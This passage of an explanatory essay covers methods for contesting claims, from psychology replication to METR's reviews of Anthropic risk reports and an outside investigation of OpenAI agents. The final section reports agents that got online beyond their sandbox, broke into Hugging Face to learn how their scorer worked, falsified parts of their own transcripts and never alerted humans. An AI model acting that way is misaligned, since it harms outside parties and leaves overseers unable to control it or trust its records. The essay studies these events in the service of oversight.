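- The poor copies pushed the results towards failure. The original authors had endorsed 69% of the plans in advance. Replications with an endorsed plan succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the rest succeeded 15.4% of the time.

The replicators, Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes the critics gave as examples. A fourth example, a study of racial attitudes repeated in Italy, had replicated successfully. They added that Many Labs had tested a small, hand-picked set of findings, and that a similar project with very large samples had confirmed only 30%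 of the findings it tested. They also argued that authors who doubted their own results may have been less willing to endorse a test of them. They concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and did not yet justify either. Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, welcomed this as agreement that there were no grounds for pessimism, although the reply had also said that optimism was not yet justified.

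Lakens, a psychologist who studies research methods, thought both sides had relied on a bad measure, the share of results that fall within a margin of error. He thought this share was almost impossible to interpret and that the original project should probably not have used it (Lakens, 2016).

An experiment could test the objection about endorsement. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) took ten of the 11 replication plans that the original authors had criticised beforehand, revised them and put them through formal peer review. They then ran the old and new versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. The typical effect was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor copying therefore explains little of the failure to replicate these ten findings. Brian Nosek, who had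 led the 2015 project, was also an author of this one, so a neutral party did not run the test, but the reviewers had approved the plans before anyone knew the results.

In the newest large replication project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to criminology. About half the papers (49.3%) replicated by the usual standard of a significant effect in the same direction. Across 13 ways of judging replication, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Tyner and colleagues warn that even a successful replication does not show that the original researchers interpreted their result correctly, because both studies may share the same faulty measure.

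The same problem arises when an outside laboratory reruns an AI company's test. Suppose a model scores 31% in the company's test and 38% in the laboratory's. The company can call this a confirmation and a critic can call it a failure, unless the two agreed beforehand how large a difference would matter.

### Registered reports

Journals have long preferred positive results, meaning those that support the hypothesis. This gives researchers a reason to leave failed studies unpublished, or to try one analysis after another until something reaches significance. The registered report removes much of that reason by moving the journal's decision to an earlier point:

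1. The researchers send the journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
4. The researchers carry out the study, and the reviewers check that they kept to the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They found positive results for the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

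Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that the gap exists because registered reports reduce selective publishing and false positives. That may not be the whole reason, since nobody assigned researchers to a format. Many registered reports are replications of doubtful findings, and researchers may choose the format when they doubt their hypothesis will be supported. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists who publish in the ordinary way correctly predict their results 96% of the time.

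Registering a plan without the journal's involvement is a weaker safeguard. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 registered plans with the papers that followed. Over half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, and over half added a new one. Readers could detect these changes by comparing the plan with the paper, but few do.

An AI company and an evaluator could use this format almost unchanged. Before testing, they would agree on the tasks, the score that would count as dangerous, and the evaluator's right to publish. The company could then not block publication of a bad result or decide afterwards that the threshold had been too strict. A third party would have to hold the plan and compare it with the final report.

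### Many analysts, one dataset

Even with honest researchers and sound data, the result can depend on who does the analysis. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The 61 analysts, from 13 countries, received records of players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain (Association for Psychological Science, *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*). The records covered each player's cards, his games with each referee and a rating of his skin tone. Each team chose its own method.

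Twenty teams found a significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. The median estimate was that a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card were 31% higher than a light-skinned player's, and estimates ranged from 11% lower to nearly three times as high. The results varied partly because teams adjusted for different things, such as a player's position. According to *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, the paper on the project, the 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of adjustments. Other analysts' ratings of the quality of each analysis did not explain the differences.

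In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) attribute most of the spread in the teams' results to a vague question. Some teams had estimated the total difference in red cards, while others had tried to isolate the referee's own prejudice. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with one precisely defined question, the results fell within a narrow range. Their criticism strengthens the case for using several analysts, because a single team would have chosen one reading of the question and nobody would have noticed the other.

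The red-card study covered one unusual dataset. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse a claim from each. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same numerical result as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The direction of a typical published result is therefore more reliable than its size. Size matters for many AI safety claims because they depend on whether a risk is above or below some level.

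A many-analyst study cannot reveal errors in the data. If the skin-tone ratings had been wrong, all 29 teams would have been wrong. Five teams studying the logs of a badly designed AI test would have the same problem.

### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree often spend years answering each other's papers without agreeing on what would settle the dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that they design and run a test together, an approach he called adversarial collaboration. He tried it with Ralph Hertwig, who disputed some of his work on errors in reasoning about probability. A third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, acted as arbiter.

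In their joint 2001 paper, Kahneman, Hertwig and their arbiter set out rules for others to follow. Each side should say in advance which results would change its mind, at least a little, and how it would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them later. Both sides should also accept that the first experiment may be inconclusive and allow each other another one. Kahneman and Hertwig ran three experiments and still disagreed about what some of the results meant, and the paper reported their disagreement.

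A later attempt went better, and both sides accepted the answer. Kahneman had found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth had found in 2021 that it kept rising. With Mellers again as arbiter, they reanalysed Killingsworth's existing data and reported in 2023 that happiness did level off, but only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people.

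The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness, which *Nature* published in 2025. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system form a whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when information about it is broadcast widely across the brain, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this.

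Leading supporters of both theories met in 2018 with researchers who backed neither. They looked for questions on which the theories' predictions differed, and registered those predictions before the main data collection. Laboratories without a stake in either theory then ran the experiment. They showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Participants had to respond only to a few target images, so that the researchers could separate seeing an image from acting on it. Some participants lay in a brain scanner, others sat under sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and a smaller group of epilepsy patients already had electrodes inside their skulls.

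| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | The back held it. The prefrontal cortex held the type of image but little about some finer details. |
| When is it active? | As long as the image is visible | In bursts when the image appears and disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image. The second burst was mostly missing. |
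| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, continuously | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Lasting synchrony at the back did not appear. There was some between frontal and visual areas. |

The consortium concluded that the results challenged important parts of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of the workspace theory can say that participants may have paid no attention to the moment an image vanished, while supporters of integrated information theory can say that the electrodes covered too little of the brain to pick up the synchrony.

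In 2023, after the first public presentation of the results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They praised how the laboratories had run the experiment, but argued that the predictions it tested came from particular supporters and did not follow from the theory's core. Other researchers thought the label was unfair and damaging to the field.

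The letter's point about predictions is serious. If a prediction doesn't follow from a theory, testing it reveals little about whether the theory is right. But the theory's supporters had agreed to these predictions in advance, so they cannot easily disown them now. The collaboration established which predictions had failed, but it didn't settle which theory is right.

Disputes about an AI model are often narrower than the one between the consciousness researchers. For example, a company may believe its model cannot help a novice grow a virus, while a biologist suspects that it can. They could agree on a laboratory task, a group of novices and a success rate that would change each side's mind. It would be harder to agree that the task fairly represents the real danger, which is the same kind of issue that divided the consciousness researchers.

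### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed a trial-like institution to judge the scientific part of public controversies, such as whether a technology is safe. A White House advisory task force he led worked out a procedure in 1976. Each side would have a case manager, who would submit a list of factual statements. The other side could accept or challenge each statement, and the two sides would cross-examine each other's experts on those still in dispute. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. They would publish an opinion on the facts and leave policy decisions to elected officials.

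The idea of a science court had support in Washington, but the government never held the trial run that the task force wanted. Minnesota's governor proposed one in the late 1970s to calm a dispute between farmers and power companies over a high-voltage line, but the two sides could not agree on its terms.

Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. Whoever frames the question can decide much of the outcome. A court that asked only whether the power line harmed health would have ignored farmers who objected to losing their land or thought the line unnecessary. Other critics expected advocates to hide the weak points in their own case, as lawyers do, and doubted that judges could be both knowledgeable and neutral. The public might also have treated a ruling as the final truth, even though later evidence could overturn it.

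These objections apply more to the judges' verdict than to the procedure before it. A list of factual statements, each marked as accepted or disputed, would help whoever decides whether a company may release a model. Cross-examination would also expose assumptions that a written report can leave vague. The decision-maker could use both without asking a panel to declare the model safe.

### Secret data and short deadlines

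Gilbert and colleagues could challenge the 2015 replications within months because the data were public. Critics cannot do this when companies keep their work private. The Open Science Collaboration mentions two industrial laboratories that tried to repeat landmark findings in cell biology and succeeded in only 11% and 25% of cases. The laboratories published no details of the studies or methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original findings were wrong or the replications were done badly.

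Publishing the data does not always allow others to reproduce a paper's results. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* examined 25 psychology papers whose authors had shared their data. The checkers reproduced the main numbers in nine papers without help and in six more after asking the authors. Most of the difficulty came from unclear descriptions of the analysis, but the errors did not seem to change the papers' conclusions.

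Replication by anyone who wants to try it requires the most openness, because nobody can repeat a test without its materials and access to the model. Many-analyst studies and adversarial collaborations can work under a confidentiality agreement, but someone must then choose the participants. If the company chooses them, it can leave out its sharpest critics. The agreement may also prevent a critic who takes part from telling the public why the evidence was unconvincing. Registered plans require the least openness, because a trusted outsider can keep a plan confidential until the test is over.

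The other difficulty is that these tests take years. Four and a half years passed between Gilbert and colleagues' comment and the experiment that tested their point about endorsement. The 2026 replication results came from a programme that began in 2019 (Zimmer, 2026, *New York Times*), and the test of consciousness theories took seven years from the first meeting to publication. An AI company that releases a new model every few weeks or months will have replaced the disputed model long before such a test ends.

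Within days, a company and its evaluators can agree on a threshold before a test, give the same results to several analysts and rerun the few most important tests. A short deadline mainly rules out slower work, such as finding that a standard test measures the wrong thing or designing a better experiment after two sides disagree. That work can continue after a release and improve the tests for the next model if the company keeps the old model and its test records available to outsiders.

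## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic about how high the risk was. But in May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's argument did not support the stated risk level. In November it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds months earlier.

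METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish, and the terms changed between reviews.

### What a risk report argues

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, has called for a new report every three to six months, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons.

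In the section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. In plainer words, they are:

1. The models probably lack strong covert abilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
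4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment too.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

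Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it has not missed a pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, which tests them for unwanted behaviour. It judges that each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is sound only if the reasons would not all fail together. If models behave well because they recognise tests, the earlier models' good record and the new models' good results could both be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

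### The pilot and the first full review

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this claim covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as well as future models within a specified scope.

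For this review, METR read drafts of the report with and without redactions, studied internal material, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed staff. It agreed with the report's conclusion. Having both drafts let METR judge the redactions. Someone who sees only the public version can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped a rival or exposed a weak point in the argument. Anthropic released METR's review together with one by two of its own researchers.

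In February 2026 Anthropic made much the same claim about a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of the report and other confidential material, which METR used again in its May review.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, which it thought might not be sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 may have behaved better because it recognised some of the tests (evaluation awareness). METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It recommended studying more closely both evaluation awareness and cases where a model disguises harmful reasoning.

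Anthropic gave METR a revised version of the report on March 3. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews on March 12, and told readers to rely on its review of the original. It also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The May 2026 review

METR next reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI systems take over research. Automated research could produce dangerous technology, including more capable AI, faster than people can make it safe. Anthropic argued as follows:

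- Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate R&D in key fields and is not close to doing so.
- AI research is the field Anthropic knows best, and it can serve as an early indicator for the others.
- Since the model can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D in any field is very low.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR read the questions and found these problems:

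- The answers were too coarse. The lowest one available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.
- The wording leaned towards a low answer. The survey's title named the capability level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and a heading asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers. Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", and the company contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that it had put strong pressure on them, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.
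- Employees may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually slowed them by about 19%.
- Sixteen responses were few.
- Full automation was the wrong test. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously.
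- Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true, but it lacked the expertise in biology and computer security to check.

METR also found a mistake in Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. After the follow-up conversations, 15 of them had put the chance below 50%, but one of the five whom Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

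METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic shared supplementary evidence with METR on March 6. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14, and two finished versions on April 27. The original version assessed the report as it stood, and the updated one allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both on May 8.

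Anthropic planned to state that one employee had not directly answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since leaving it out had slightly overstated the survey's result. METR therefore removed two of its nine objections from the updated review. It kept the other seven because better wording in the report could not fix the survey or supply the missing arguments. METR recommended that future surveys have more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking figures such as spending on AI research, which might show an acceleration earlier.

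METR again told readers to rely on the original review. Both versions have an appendix explaining the differences between them, so anyone can see which objections METR removed and why. American audit firms, by contrast, contest their inspectors' draft findings in private, so investors never learn what changed. Even with METR's appendix, readers can't compare the finished reviews with the draft Anthropic saw on April 14. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It did not, and it redacted nothing, but METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

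### Rejecting an argument without claiming danger

METR rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from whether it agreed with the claim itself. These were its ratings for the main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot automate R&D in key fields and is not close | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
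| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

A reader can consistently reject an argument and accept its conclusion, because weak evidence changes a probability only slightly. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% chance that Opus 4.6 can automate dangerous research, and thinks the survey had a 90% chance of turning out as it did if the model can't do this and a 60% chance if it can. The survey then lowers the reader's estimate only to about 3.4%.

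The months of public use are further evidence. If a harmless model would get through them without a credible report of automation 95% of the time, and a dangerous one only 20% of the time, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.7%. These figures are invented, but they show how METR could reject the survey as proof and still think the risk very low.

This way of supporting a conclusion works only after a release, because a company that is still deciding whether to release a model has no record of public use to cite. If its argument fails at that stage, neither the company nor its reviewers have good grounds for confidence. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues "critical" if Anthropic could not supply it. METR uses that grade only for flaws that make it disagree with the main conclusion. The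 May review therefore contains no critical issues, even though METR thought the argument had failed, and a reader who looked only at the grades could easily conclude that the argument had succeeded.

The review was also out of date when it appeared. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR's agreement that the risk was very low applied only to those. Anthropic had already introduced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April. The company first had models of that class in February, according to a letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

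### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to cyberattacks its models had carried out during tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic discovered that one of its filters had contained a gap for eleven months. The rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it.

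Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic engaged them before it announced that METR staff would work inside the company. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. They had less information than METR had a year earlier for the pilot, when it could interview staff, even though Anthropic now rated the risk higher. According to thezvi, they questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review and again did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but kept all their conclusions.

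METR examined automated R&D much more closely. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed employees. This access mattered because Model 2, one of the models in the August report, was used heavily at Anthropic but was not available to the public.

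The disputed threshold was an early warning. Anthropic thinks automated R&D may start to become a problem once there is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". This criterion partly answers METR's objection in May because it concerns the speed of research and can be met before full automation. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February, though that doesn't prove that METR's criticism prompted the update.

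In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

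METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

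The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data therefore fit a rate on either side of the doubling threshold, and better arithmetic would not settle the disagreement. Someone has to decide whether a warning counts once the company can no longer rule out a doubling, or only when it can demonstrate one. The first reading is more sensible because an early warning is meant to give people time to prepare. Anthropic could avoid the argument next time by stating in advance which end of the interval counts.

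### Redacted evidence

Anthropic made no redactions to METR's May and October reviews but many to its November review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared with the November review, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say which depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

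Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy.

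McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since a recipe for faster AI research could well increase the danger that METR was studying. It also suits Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and an outsider can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one. A second reviewer could check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence under a confidentiality agreement, without revealing anything to rivals. This would be worthwhile because, as METR acknowledges, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

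### Building an independent case

A reviewer of a company's report starts from the company's questions, definitions and evidence, so bad inferences are easy to find but dangers the company never considered are harder to notice. METR therefore planned in late 2025 to make its own regular assessments of whole companies and combine them into public reports on the industry (METR, 2025).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might intentionally cause harm, and in particular whether they could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run outside the company's control. METR studied the four companies between February 16 and March 16, looking at what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might attempt them and whether they would have the opportunity.

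The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public evidence of its own could be published. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's posts about the project, says that the companies had no editorial control over the public report. METR added that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

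METR therefore had more freedom here than in its May review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. It could also ask all four companies the same question. A review of one company's report can't show whether its rivals are safer. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the private reports may contain criticism that the public will never see.

Reviewing a company's own case has a different advantage, which is that the company has committed itself in writing. Anthropic had to correct its survey result because it had published a specific statement that turned out to be wrong. An independent assessment may contain better evidence without exposing a mistake of that kind by any company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies mostly don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that they should publish the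 evidence itself. The survey and the doubling threshold are partial exceptions, and METR could be most precise about them.

### What a negative review obliges anyone to do

None of METR's verdicts required Anthropic to delay a model, change a rating or even reply. As thezvi notes, Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review under its scaling policy, which is weaker than a promise to obtain one. Anthropic did answer some of METR's reviews, but its corrections in May and McCandlish's reply in November were voluntary. The reviews were therefore not quite contestation, if that means a challenge that somebody has to answer.

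*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has and some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges is clearly right about authority. The ties are a reason for caution, and nobody knows whether reviewers without them would have been harsher, but they have not stopped METR from twice publishing findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

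Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could give a review more force. Its members have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust may request an external review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote. If it did, Anthropic's managers would no longer decide on their own whether a review took place. As thezvi reads the policy, the Trust also has a role in approving major advances in capability, along with the chief executive and the board. It could therefore ask for written answers to METR's remaining objections before approving the next advance.

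## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic, which dealt with arguments that harm was unlikely, this investigation dealt with harm that had already happened.

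An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Hundreds of them got online, worked together and broke into Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. They took login credentials, private code and some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

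### Terms and access

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, would assess the agents' behaviour. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt did the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the terms:

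- Questions. The two sides agreed on seven, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.
- Exclusions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.
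- Dates. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records the investigators read came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period.
- Money. METR took no payment. OpenAI did provide free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.
- Publication. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. The private report had more than 100.

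The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen, each recording an agent's actions and written reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, as well as the messages agents had left for one another.

On a second two-day visit, the investigators tested whether this set was complete. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could identify the agent for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited them back for two more days and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search whose terms the investigators knew. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93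 to the exact action that produced them and matched six more to an agent.

The fuller records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the false entries were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

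The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model.

### Letting AI agents read the evidence

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of words. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with transcript passages chosen mostly by the agents.

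The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. One left out a lot of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent check the episode, it suggested that the first analysis agent had been too harsh, because the other attackers had approved the plan.

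GPT-5.6 Sol also powered the remaining 5% or so of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The examiner and some of the agents it examined were copies of one model, which is an extreme case of the problem of shared blind spots. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check. Without AI, the investigators could not have covered this much material in the time they had.

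### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed that the scoring program would also check their method.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. An analysis agent examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time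 to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The attack was useless for its purpose because the agents were wrong about the scorer, which in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got their answers.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did.

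### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own report the same day, drawing on the outside investigators' work. The investigators did not see the report in advance and had no mandate to check it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the report, calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer, so it differs from the investigators' account more in emphasis than in fact. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would discourage an agent trying to copy them but would do little about one trying to fool the scorer.

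The larger difference is in what the accounts cover. OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents first used a shared software service to leave each other notes. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service, and it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack began four days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

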